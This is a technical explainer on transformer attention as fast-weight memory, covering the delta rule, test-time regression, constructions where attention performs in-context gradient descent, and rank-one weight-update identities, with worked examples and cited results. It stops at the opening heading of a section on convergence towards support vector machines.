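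In 2020, Katharopoulos and colleagues derived the recurrent form with a feature map $\phi$ and the denominator, which their layer computes from a second running total, the vector $z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \phi(k_j)$. They designed the model for speed, and it generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster than a standard transformer. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) then showed that such layers are formally equivalent to the fast-weight controllers of the early 1990s.

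Irie and Gershman point out that Jimmy Ba and colleagues had regrouped the sum before either paper, in 2016, for a related recurrent network. They add that the algebra matches a 1964 result by Mark Aizerman and colleagues, who showed that the perceptron, an early neural network, has two equivalent forms. One summarises the training examples in a set of weights, which corresponds to the fast-weight matrix. The other keeps the examples and compares each new input with all of them, which corresponds to linear attention written as a sum over tokens.

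Like the kernel-smoother identity, this one holds for any weights, trained or random. It also lets us predict when the layer will fail, because the size of $S$ does not depend on the length of the text.

### How many associations fit

Suppose $S$ holds $n$ pairs, and the query is the key of pair $i$. The output is

$$S k_i = \|k_i\|^2\, v_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (k_j \cdot k_i)\, v_j.$$

If the keys have length 1, the first term is the correct value and the sum is interference from the other pairs. The interference is zero for every choice of values only if the keys are all orthogonal (at right angles) to each other. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, so a head with 64-dimensional keys can store at most 64 associations without interference.

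If the keys point in random directions, interference grows gradually as pairs are added, with no sharp limit. For unrelated values of equal length that average to zero, the expected squared length of the interference is $(n-1)/d$ times the squared length of a value. With 64 dimensions, the interference is typically half as long as a value at 17 pairs and as long as a value at 65.

A feature map changes the relevant dimension from that of $k$ to that of $\phi(k)$. Katharopoulos and colleagues used a $\phi$ that replaces each entry $x$ with $x + 1$ if it is positive and with $e^x$ otherwise. This keeps the dimension the same, and because all the new entries are positive, two transformed keys can be nearly but never exactly orthogonal. Squaring the dot product corresponds to a $\phi$ that lists all products of two entries. A 64-dimensional key has 4,096 such products, of which 2,080 are distinct.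 The memory can then hold more, but according to Katharopoulos and colleagues, the recurrent form takes less computation than softmax attention only when the sequence has more than $d^2$ tokens, which is 4,096 in this case.

A text of a few thousand tokens has far more than 64 pairs to store. Training can reduce this problem by producing slow weights that give unimportant tokens short keys or values, so that these tokens barely change $S$. But if the model has to recall an arbitrary detail on request, the unimportant tokens can't be identified in advance.

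### Correcting instead of adding

The additive update also causes errors when we reuse a key. If we write the value 5 under a key of length 1 and later write 8 under the same key, reading with that key returns 13, the sum. Writing the same key-value pair twice doubles the stored value.

A better rule would first check what the memory already returns for the key. Measure the error of the memory on the new pair by

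$$L(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \|v - S k\|^2.$$

Its gradient with respect to $S$ is $-(v - Sk)\,k^\top$, and one step of gradient descent with step size $\beta$ gives

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + \beta_i\, (v_i - S_{i-1} k_i)\, k_i^\top.$$

This is the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff introduced in 1960 for training a network's ordinary weights. It writes only the difference between the new value and the value the memory returns. Schlag and colleagues put it inside the attention layer, in a design now called DeltaNet. The slow weights in DeltaNet also compute the step size $\beta_i$ from each token.

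Multiplying both sides by $k_i$ shows what the memory returns after the update:

$$S_i k_i = (1 - \beta_i \|k_i\|^2)\, S_{i-1} k_i + \beta_i \|k_i\|^2\, v_i.$$

With a key of length 1 and a step of $\beta = 1$, the new value replaces the old one. After writing 5 and then 8 to the same key, the memory returns 8. With $\beta = 0.5$, it returns 2.5 after the first write and 5.25 after the second, so $\beta$ sets how far each write moves the stored value toward the new one. If $\beta_i \|k_i\|^2$ exceeds 2, each write increases the error, which is one reason to normalise the keys. Irie and Gershman recommend scaling them to length 1.

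Different keys can still interfere. Suppose we store 5 under the key $(1, 0)$ and then 8 under the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both keys have length 1, but they are not orthogonal.

| Memory | Matrix $S$ | Read at first key (stored 5) | Read at second key (stored 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | (9.8, 6.4) | 9.8 | 11 |
| Delta rule, step 1 | (8, 4) | 8 | 8 |
| Exact least squares | (5, 6.25) | 5 | 8 |

The delta rule returns the right value for the latest key but no longer does so for the earlier one. Because the two keys are linearly independent (neither is a multiple of the other), some matrix returns both values, and least squares finds it. The same is true of any $d$ linearly independent keys, whatever their values and even if the keys are far from orthogonal. Any further key is a linear combination of those $d$, so its value is determined by theirs. The delta rule therefore uses the matrix's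 capacity better than addition does, but it still cannot store arbitrary values for more than $d$ keys.

The rule also lets a layer carry out computations that addition cannot, such as deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones (its parity). Suppose the memory is a single number $S$ that starts at 1, with $k = 1$ and $v = 0$. A step size of 0 leaves $S$ unchanged, and a step size of 2 changes it to $S + 2(0 - S) = -S$. If the layer uses a step size of 2 for every one and 0 for every zero, the sign of $S$ records the parity of a string of any length. Irie and Gershman therefore stress that implementations should allow step sizes up to 2.

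*Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (Irie, Yau and Gershman, 2025) includes results from earlier work by Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues, who trained models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, DeltaNet scored 100 on parity and a standard transformer scored 2.2.

### The experiments of 2021

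Schlag and colleagues tested the capacity limit by training layers to store a list of associations and return the value for a given key. With 64-dimensional keys, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 associations, close to the predicted 64. This confirms that the limit affects trained layers as well as hand-built ones. It also shows that the learned keys were much closer to orthogonal than random keys are.

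They also trained small language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity.

| Attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Linear attention, additive update | 38.3 |
| Linear attention, delta rule | 35.5 |
| Softmax attention | 34.1 |

The delta rule removed two-thirds of the gap between linear and softmax attention. The models in the table are tiny by current standards, but Irie and Gershman report that DeltaNet also consistently beats the additive version on tasks that include language modelling, game playing and image generation. For several years, DeltaNet's main drawback was slow training, because it had to process tokens one after another. In 2024 Songlin Yang and colleagues found a way to train it in parallel. Large models, including versions of Kimi and Qwen, now use variants of the delta rule in many of their layers.

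### Why softmax attention does not fit in a matrix

The derivation of $S$ depends on moving the query out of the sum. In softmax attention the query is inside an exponential together with the key. The only way to separate them is to write the exponential as a dot product of features, $\exp(q \cdot k) = \phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$. When $q$ and $k$ are single numbers, the power series of the exponential provides the features:

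$$e^{qk} = \sum_{m=0}^{\infty} \frac{q^m}{\sqrt{m!}}\, \frac{k^m}{\sqrt{m!}}, \qquad \phi(k) = \Big(1,\; k,\; \frac{k^2}{\sqrt{2}},\; \frac{k^3}{\sqrt{6}},\; \ldots\Big).$$

The list of features is infinite. Truncating it gives an approximation, but the number of features grows very fast with the dimension of the keys. For 64-dimensional keys, the terms up to the second power need 2,145 distinct features, and those up to the fourth power need 814,385.

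Every $\phi$ with a finite number $D$ of features has this problem. For any $n$ different keys, the $n \times n$ matrix with entries $\exp(k_i \cdot k_j)$ has full rank $n$, but a matrix of dot products between vectors with $D$ features has rank at most $D$. Any finite $\phi$ must therefore give some wrong weights once the number of keys exceeds $D$.

Some designs use random features, whose dot products approximate the exponential on average. Schlag and colleagues note that one such method, FAVOR+, matches the memory of softmax attention only with infinitely many features. Irie and Gershman say that these approximations have not performed well in practice.

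A standard transformer does not need $\phi$, because it keeps every key and value and computes the exponentials again for each query. If keys and values have 128 entries each, the fast-weight matrix has 16,384 numbers, while the stored keys and values take up 256 numbers per token. They outgrow the matrix at the 65th token and reach 2.56 million numbers after 10,000 tokens. As Katharopoulos and colleagues wrote, any transformer layer with causal masking is a recurrent network, in theory even one with softmax. But the state of the softmax version either has infinitely many dimensions or grows with the text, so the capacity limit of $S$ does not apply to it.

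Irie and Gershman observe that a layer with plain dot products could store every key and value forever and would still compute exactly what the fixed-size matrix computes. The softmax makes the longer list useful because it can separate similar keys. In the example with the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, whose stored values are 5 and 8, softmax attention with a score scale of 1 returns 6.2 at the first key and 6.8 at the second. If the queries are ten times as long, it returns 5.05 and 7.95. The same change would only multiply the output of a fast-weight matrix by ten.

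Irie, Yau and Gershman measured how much this matters in language models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which they trained on 15 billion tokens. They averaged accuracy over six tests of general language ability, mostly common-sense reasoning, and over three tests that depend on retrieving details from a given text.

| Model | General tests | Retrieval tests |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax transformer, 340 million | 47.6% | 44.7% |
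| DeltaNet, 340 million | 46.8% | 17.4% |
| Softmax transformer, 1.3 billion | 53.0% | 53.3% |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion | 52.3% | 28.8% |

The models score nearly the same on the general tests, but the transformer does much better on retrieval, where a memory of fixed size should do worst. An explanation of standard transformers as fast-weight memories would not account for this ability. However, the comparison does not isolate capacity as the cause, because the two layers also differ in how sharply they can select a key. Irie and colleagues also left out the short convolution that recent versions of DeltaNet normally include.

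### Layers as regression solvers

Both the kernel smoother and the delta rule fit something to pairs of keys and values. Wang and colleagues turn this resemblance into a general scheme, test-time regression. Each layer looks for a function $m$ that maps the keys seen so far to their values,

$$\min_{m} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \le i} \gamma_j\, \|v_j - m(k_j)\|^2,$$

and then outputs $m(q_i)$. The designer chooses the weights $\gamma_j$, the kind of function and the method of minimising. "Test time" means that the fitting happens whenever the model reads a text, with no change to the slow weights.

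Linear attention comes from choosing equal weights and a linear function $m(k) = Sk$. Once the keys span the whole space, the exact least-squares solution is

$$S = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} v_j k_j^\top\Big) \Big(\sum_{j \le i} k_j k_j^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The first bracket is the additive memory. The second corrects for overlap among the keys, and linear attention omits it. Wang and colleagues therefore describe linear attention as least squares that ignores the correlations between the dimensions of the keys. Linear attention matches the least-squares solution only if the keys are orthonormal, meaning orthogonal and of length 1.

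Linear attention's additive memory is also exactly what a single gradient step of size 1 produces, starting from $S = 0$, on the error over all pairs at once. The gradient at zero is $-\sum_j v_j k_j^\top$, so this holds for any keys. Proofs that attention can carry out gradient descent on examples in a prompt rely on the same fact.

The scheme predicts that linear attention will do badly when keys are correlated. In the synthetic forecasting test by Wang and colleagues, which had correlated keys and an abrupt change of dynamics, linear attention indeed had the highest error. Exact least squares also failed to adapt after the change, because it gave old and new pairs equal weight. Several layers address this by letting old pairs fade:

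$$S_i = \gamma_i S_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top, \qquad 0 \le \gamma_i \le 1.$$

RetNet uses a constant $\gamma$, and Mamba-2 computes $\gamma$ from each token. In the regression scheme, both models correspond to least squares that gives older pairs less weight, again without the correction for overlap. Gated DeltaNet combines fading with the delta rule. Wang and colleagues show that this model takes one gradient step per token on the squared error plus a penalty on the size of $S$, if the values and step sizes are rescaled to match.

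However, the same layer update can come from different objectives. Irie and Gershman derive the additive rule from the loss $-v^\top S k$, which rewards agreement with the value and has no minimum. One gradient step per token on this loss gives the same matrix as one step on the squared error over all pairs. A gradient step also need not improve the fit. In the parity example, a step of 2 takes $S$ from 1 to $-1$ while the target is 0, so the layer solves the task without reducing the squared error.

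The scheme also assumes that the key-value pairs are already formed. To continue "Hakuna Matata ... Hakuna" correctly, a memory must have stored "Matata" under a key made from the previous word. A layer that computes both key and value from the same token cannot do this by itself. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why many recurrent language models perform much worse without the short convolution, which mixes the last few tokens into each key.

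In this scheme, softmax attention is a kernel smoother, which fits a local constant. The scheme requires weights that depend only on the distance between query and key, and query-key normalisation meets this requirement. A layer that keeps the exponential but drops the denominator approximates kernel regression and, like linear attention, ignores the overlap among keys.

| Layer | Regression | Match |
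|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | One gradient step from zero on all pairs | Exact |
| Linear attention | Full least squares | Exact only for orthonormal keys |
| RetNet, Mamba-2 | Least squares favouring recent pairs | Approximate |
| DeltaNet | One gradient step per token | Exact |
| Gated DeltaNet | One gradient step per token, with a penalty on $S$ | Exact after rescaling |
| Softmax attention, normalised queries and keys | Local constant with distance-based weights | Exact |
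| Softmax attention, varying key lengths | Local constant with distance-based weights | Approximate |
| Exponential attention without the denominator | Kernel regression | Approximate |

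## Proofs that attention can carry out gradient descent

The additive memory of linear attention equals the result of one gradient step from zero on its key-value pairs. If the prompt contains solved examples, and a head uses each example's input as the key and its answer as the value, this is a step of linear regression on the prompt, and the head's output is the resulting prediction. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) used this fact in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* to show that a stack of linear attention layers can carry out many steps of gradient descent.

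### One step by two routes

Let the model be $y = Wx$, and let the prompt contain $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new input $x_q$. Von Oswald and colleagues use half the average squared error as the loss:

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|W x_i - y_i\|^2.$$

At $W = 0$ the gradient is $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$. One step of size $\eta$ therefore gives

$$W_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i^\top, \qquad W_1 x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i \cdot x_q)\, y_i.$$

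Apart from the constant $\eta/N$, the last expression is linear attention with the inputs as keys, the answers as values and the new input as the query.

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.2 and a new input of 3, one step of gradient descent from a slope of 0 gives a slope of $0.1 \times (2 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 2) = 1$ and predicts 3. Attention makes the same prediction without computing a slope. It multiplies the query, 3, by the keys, 1 and 2, to get weights of 3 and 6, then computes $0.1 \times (3 \cdot 2 + 6 \cdot 4) = 3$. Both examples fit $y = 2x$, so the right answer is 6, and one step moves the prediction halfway there from 0.

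### The weights, and further steps

To turn this into a transformer layer, von Oswald and colleagues put each example into a single token $(x_j, y_j)$. The new input's token is $(x_q, 0)$. For a start at zero, the matrices are

$$W_Q = W_K = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\, I,$$

where $P$ is the head's output matrix. The queries and keys keep only the input half of each token. The values keep only the answer half, with its sign reversed. Since a transformer layer adds its output to what was there, the inputs stay the same and each answer changes to

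$$y_j \;\leftarrow\; y_j - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i \cdot x_j)\, y_i = y_j - W_1 x_j.$$

This is the residual, the part of the answer the fitted model does not yet account for. The slot for the missing answer starts at 0 and becomes $-W_1 x_q$, so reversing its sign at the end gives the prediction.

The next gradient step can be computed from the examples' inputs and residuals alone, and the tokens now contain both. A second layer with the same weights therefore takes a second step, and $K$ layers take $K$ steps.

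| | First example's answer | Second example's answer | Slot for the new answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| After layer 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 |

Ekin Akyürek and colleagues published a different construction at about the same time. According to von Oswald and colleagues, it needs several layers in sequence, including MLPs, to carry out a single step of gradient descent.

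The simpler construction must omit the softmax, and from the second layer on, no token may attend to the new input, whose slot now contains a prediction instead of an answer. In the example, including that slot in the second layer would lower the prediction from 3 to 1.8. The examples must also attend to one another in both directions. Under the causal mask of a language model, the first example would attend only to itself in layer 1, and the prediction after layer 2 would be 4.74, which is closer to 6 but is not what gradient descent computes.

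Real prompts put each input and its answer in separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that an earlier attention layer can combine the two by using position vectors to copy each answer into the token before it, which holds the input. In a language model, tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the layer would have to copy the input forward into the answer's token instead.

An MLP can extend the construction to nonlinear functions. If the MLP comes first and turns each input $x$ into features $m(x)$, the attention layer takes its gradient step on a linear model of those features. With $m(x) = x^2$, for example, the model could learn $y = 3x^2$ from a prompt. The function $m$ stays fixed, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would usually adjust it too.

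Von Oswald and colleagues report that small trained models came close to their construction, and two sets of theorems help explain why they might.

### The best possible single layer

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) derives the weights that minimise the prediction error of one linear attention layer on random regression problems. Each problem has $n$ examples, with inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$ and true coefficients drawn from a standard Gaussian.

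If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, a single plain gradient step does badly. Suppose the variance is 4 in one direction and 1 in another. With many examples, a step from zero moves the first coefficient four times as far, relative to its true value, as the second. No single step size suits both. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix $A$, which can give each direction its own step size:

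$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t - A\, \nabla L(\beta_t).$$

Ahn and colleagues prove that the best single layer takes exactly one such step. In a direction where the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$, the step size is

$$a_i = \frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

With unlimited examples, the best step size approaches $1/\lambda_i$, which is 0.25 for a variance of 4 and 1 for a variance of 1. With ten examples, the best step sizes are smaller, about 0.20 and 0.63, because a short prompt gives a noisy estimate of the gradient.

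The architecture largely determines the form of the theorem's result. A layer of this kind can output a sum of the answers with weights $x_i^\top A\, x_q$, and for any matrix $A$ such a sum is one preconditioned gradient descent step from zero. The layer could also add some other terms, but the theorem shows that they cannot lower the error. The main discovery is therefore which matrix $A$ to use.

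The theory is weaker for deeper models. Ahn and colleagues show that $L$ layers with weights of a restricted form carry out $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent. For two layers, they prove that a best set of symmetric weights in this form gives each coordinate its own step size, provided the inputs have equal variance in every direction. For more layers, they prove only that the gradient of the training loss comes arbitrarily close to zero within a family of weights where each $A$ is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$. A point with zero gradient may not be the best solution, and they show that the loss can have several such points.

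The analysis by Ahn and colleagues accounts for an earlier finding by von Oswald and colleagues that trained models with several layers outperform plain gradient descent and are better described by a variant they named GD++. In GD++, each layer also changes the inputs, multiplying them by $I - \gamma X X^\top$, where $X$ contains the prompt's inputs and $\gamma$ is a tuned number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so that one step size suits all directions better at the next layer. When Ahn and colleagues allow the weights to alter the inputs as well as the answers, they find points of near-zero gradient. These points correspond to GD++ when the inputs have equal variance in every direction.

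One of their theorems also covers a layer that is linear except that it sets negative query-key products to zero. The best weights for such inputs have the same structure, with a different step size. This result assumes that some of the weights are zero from the start.

### Where training leads one layer

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that training can converge to a global optimum, even though the loss is not convex and training might in principle get stuck elsewhere. The proof assumes that the initial weights are small and have a particular block structure. It also assumes training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on an unlimited supply of prompts with $N$ examples each.

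Given a new prompt with $M$ examples, the trained layer predicts

$$\hat{y} = x_q^\top\, \Gamma^{-1} \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i\Big), \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{N}\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\, I,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of their variances. This is the same step that Ahn and colleagues derived. Ordinary least squares would use the inverse of $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ in place of $\Gamma^{-1}$. It computes its correction from the inputs in the prompt, while the trained layer always applies the correction that suited its training data. When the prompts are long and the new inputs resemble the training inputs, the two nearly agree.

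Suppose a layer was trained on long prompts whose inputs have a mean square of 2.5, so that $\Gamma^{-1}$ is 0.4. Given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule $y = 2x$, and the new input 3, it predicts $3 \times 0.4 \times 5 = 6$, which is correct. If the inputs double and the rule stays the same, the examples become (2, 4) and (4, 8), and the new input becomes 6. Least squares predicts 12, which is correct, but the layer predicts $6 \times 0.4 \times 20 = 48$. In general, when the inputs are $c$ times as large as in training, the layer's prediction is about $c^2$ times the right answer.

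Zhang and colleagues conclude that the layer does not implement ordinary least squares, even though its predictions look similar on familiar data. The failure is consistent with the gradient-descent account, because a gradient step with a fixed step size overshoots in the same way when the inputs grow. The account therefore correctly predicts a weakness that the layer's good predictions alone would not reveal.

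Other changes do less harm. The layer handles noisy answers and unusual coefficients, and if the true relation is curved, it approximates the best straight-line fit. But short training prompts leave an error that remains however long the new prompt is. For example, if the inputs have 20 independent coordinates of variance 1 and the training prompts have 40 examples, $\Gamma$ is 1.525 times the identity, and the layer's output approaches only about 66% of the right value as the new prompt grows.

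Zhang and colleagues also analysed training in which the input covariance changes from prompt to prompt, and this variety does not solve the problem of rescaled inputs. The layer still learns one fixed matrix, which cannot suit every prompt. When each variance comes from an exponential distribution with mean 1, for example, the average prediction on long prompts is a third of the correct value.

Zhang and colleagues trained larger transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, which has softmax attention, MLPs and many layers, on the same kind of problem. These models tolerated changes in covariance better than smaller ones, especially after varied training, but they still did worse than least squares when the variance was nine times the training level. They probably learned something other than one gradient step with a fixed matrix.

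### Softmax attention as a kernel gradient step

*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) extends the construction to a setting closer to that of language models, which use softmax attention and choose among discrete tokens. The prompt's examples belong to $C$ classes, and each answer $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The model computes a score for every class and turns the scores into probabilities with a final softmax. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

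With all weights at zero, the model gives every class a probability of $1/C$. The first gradient step then adds a term proportional to $(x_i \cdot x_q)(y_i - 1/C)$ for each example. The $1/C$ part changes every class's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The remaining sum is again linear attention over the answers.

To get from linear to softmax attention, they apply the same step to a linear model of features $\phi(x)$. The dot product $\phi(x_i) \cdot \phi(x_q)$ is a kernel $k(x_i, x_q)$, so the class scores after one step are

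$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x_i, x_q)\, y_i.$$

This method, kernel gradient descent, works even with infinitely many features, because the result depends on the features only through the kernel. For input vectors of length 1, a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$ again gives the numerator of softmax attention, $\exp(x_i \cdot x_q/\sigma^2)$, up to a constant factor.

The denominator is harder to accommodate, since no ordinary gradient step divides by the total similarity between the examples and the new input. Dragutinović and colleagues absorb it into the step size:

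$$\eta(x_q) = \frac{c\, n\, e^{1/\sigma^2}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(x_i \cdot x_q/\sigma^2)},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The step is smaller when many examples lie close to the new input. With this choice the class scores are exactly $c$ times the output of softmax attention.

The derivation covers one layer with one head. It assumes that every input has length 1, that the weights start at zero and that each token contains both an input and its answer. Dragutinović and colleagues say that layer normalisation makes the assumption about length reasonable. A bigger concession is that the step size depends on the question, so the answers don't all come from a single fitted model. Ordinary gradient descent fits one model to the examples and can then apply it to any input.

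The class scores are also a Nadaraya-Watson estimate multiplied by $c$. If three examples of classes A, B and A have attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the scores are $0.76c$ for A and $0.24c$ for B. For one layer, kernel smoothing and kernel gradient descent therefore describe the same calculation, and comparing outputs cannot distinguish them. The denominator arises more naturally in kernel smoothing, because no special step size is needed. The two descriptions would differ with more layers, where later gradient descent steps should work on residuals, but this derivation covers only one layer.

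### The dual form

So far the argument has turned attention into gradient descent. It also works in reverse. When gradient descent trains a linear layer, every training input $x_t$ changes the weights by an outer product, so the final weight matrix and its output are

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\, x_t^\top, \qquad W x = W_0 x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t \cdot x)\, e_t.$$

Here $W_0$ contains the starting weights, and the error signal $e_t$ is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, times the learning rate. The second formula, the layer's dual form, extends the 1964 result on the perceptron to a matrix of weights. It is linear attention over the whole history of training, with training inputs as keys and error signals as values. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) points out that this form is exact for every linear layer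 inside a deep network trained by gradient descent.

In the earlier example, the two gradient steps together produce four entries, with keys 1, 2, 1 and 2 and error signals 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. A query of 3 gives these entries weights of 3, 6, 3 and 6, and the weighted sum of the error signals is 4.5, the same prediction as before.

This method is impractical for large networks because the memory it needs grows with every example in every training step. Irie and colleagues used it on small image classifiers and language models to see which training examples contributed to a given output. They also note that if a new input is orthogonal to all the training inputs, the layer returns $W_0 x$, the same output it would have given before training.

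Dai and colleagues applied the same algebra to linear attention when they described GPT models as implicitly fine-tuning themselves on their prompts. But the dual form alone cannot establish this, because the values must be error signals for the task in the prompt. In the first step from zero, these signals are proportional to the answers, so von Oswald's first layer needs only the answers as values. In later steps, they are proportional to the residuals, which the construction has to compute layer by layer. An arbitrary attention head adds up whatever its value matrix produces. The result may be a gradient update only on a loss like $-v^\top S k$, which is unrelated to the task in the prompt.

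### The context as a change to the MLP's weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, avoid the assumption of linear attention altogether. They consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for the current token on its own, and $a_C$ the output for the same token after a context $C$. With the context, the MLP starts by computing $W a_C$. Dherin and colleagues look for a change $\Delta W$ that produces the same result without the context:

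$$(W + \Delta W)\, a = W a_C, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \Delta W\, a = W(a_C - a).$$

If $a$ is not zero, one solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W (a_C - a)\, a^\top}{\|a\|^2}.$$

Multiplying by $a$ confirms this, since $a^\top a = \|a\|^2$. Everything after this first multiplication is then the same. The change is an outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one, and Dherin and colleagues prove that it is the smallest change that works.

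For example, let $W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, $a = (2, 0)$ and $a_C = (2, 1)$. With the context, the MLP computes $W a_C = (5, 1)$. The formula gives $\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$, and multiplying $W + \Delta W$ by $(2, 0)$ also gives $(5, 1)$.

A standard block needs one more correction because the attention output bypasses the MLP as well as entering it. Removing the context therefore also changes what the block adds directly to the token's vector, and Dherin and colleagues add the missing difference to the MLP's final bias. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extend the result to every token position, every block and the usual arrangement of layer normalisation. They checked the extended result on a five-layer transformer trained for regression.

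Because many current models have no biases, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) put the correction into other parameters, such as the MLP's last matrix, in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. Their version covers the designs of Llama and Gemma, as well as mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs. They asked Gemma 3 for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. Then they removed the prompt, changed the weights according to the formula and generated the same text. They had to recompute the changes for every token.

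### What the identity explains

The derivation needs only the fact that a rank-one matrix can map any nonzero vector to any target, and it uses no property of attention or of trained weights. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the identity holds for any prompt and any weights, even untrained ones. A transformer at initialisation that reads random letters therefore also undergoes an implicit weight update in this sense, although it has learned nothing, and so does a trained model that infers the wrong pattern from its examples and answers incorrectly.

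The identity therefore cannot explain why some networks learn from a prompt and others do not. It also yields no predictions in advance, because computing $\Delta W$ requires $a_C$, which comes from running the attention layer on the context. Dherin and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may depend less on the internals of attention than on neural networks' ability to transfer changes in their input to their weights. That seems too strong, since networks that don't learn in context also have this ability.

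The identity reveals little about mechanism, as GPT-J shows. Each GPT-J layer runs its attention and MLP in parallel on the same input, so the attention output does not enter that layer's MLP. Goldwaser and colleagues can still write the whole effect of attention as a change to the MLP's output weights. The change reproduces the correct output, but it places the effect in the MLP, which did not cause it. They also note that infinitely many changes would work, and that the equivalence does not imply that a transformer actually executes this learning algorithm.

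Dherin and colleagues also describe the changes as gradient descent. Each token added to the context moves the implied weights from $W_i$ to $W_{i+1}$, and each move is a gradient step on some loss. But they point out that any sequence of additive changes can be described this way. If the change is $G$, the loss $-\mathrm{tr}(G^\top W)$ has gradient $-G$, so a gradient step of size 1 adds $G$ to the weights. The loss becomes meaningful when it matches the task. With linear attention and specially chosen weights, they recover a least-squares gradient step like the one in von Oswald's construction.

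Their experiments are better evidence, because the results could have come out differently. In a transformer trained on linear regression, they compared the implicit weight changes with those from fine-tuning the MLP on the same examples. Both reduced the error at a similar rate and pointed in similar directions. With attention, each additional example changed the implied weights less and less, but when they replaced attention with a recurrent layer, the changes did not converge. This suggests that the size and direction of the implicit update can be informative even though its existence is not. So far the comparison covers only small regression problems.

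Ordinary fine-tuning also produces one set of weights for all inputs, whereas $\Delta W$ depends on the current token through both $a$ and $a_C$. Dherin and colleagues looked for a single weight change that would work for every token. They fitted it by least squares to up to 100 sample queries in a one-layer regression model, and its accuracy on new queries improved as the number of samples grew. Unlike the identity, this fit is an approximation and can fail, so its success would show that the context affects different inputs consistently.

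*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) lists the implicit low-rank update alongside other explanations of in-context learning, including Bayesian inference, gradient descent and induction heads, which continue a pattern by copying what followed it earlier. The update is compatible with all of them because the same formula gives a weight change with the same effect, whichever process turns $a$ into $a_C$.

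## Proofs that training drives attention towards a support vector machine

The algebraic identities hold for any weights, so they don't determine which weights training produces. Zhang and colleagues showed that the weights of one layer of linear attention converge to a fixed matrix. Under certain conditions, the weights of a softmax layer instead grow without bound, while their direction approaches that of the solution to a support vector machine problem.

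A support vector machine (SVM) separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap. Label the points in one group 1 and those in the other −1. A vector $w$ separates the groups if $w \cdot x_i$ is positive for every point labelled 1 and negative for every point labelled −1. Usually many vectors do this, and the SVM picks the shortest one that clears a fixed threshold:

$$\min_{w}\; \|w\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \;\text{ for every } i.$$

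The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. For this solution it equals $1/\|w\|$, so the shortest vector gives the widest margin. Suppose the points (1, 1) and (4, 0) have the label 1 and the point (−1, −1) has the label −1. The solution is $w = (0.5, 0.5)$, with a margin of about 1.41. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie at the edge of the gap and are the support vectors. They alone determine the solution, so moving (4, 0) to (5, 0) would not change $w$.

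### Why gradient descent finds the widest gap

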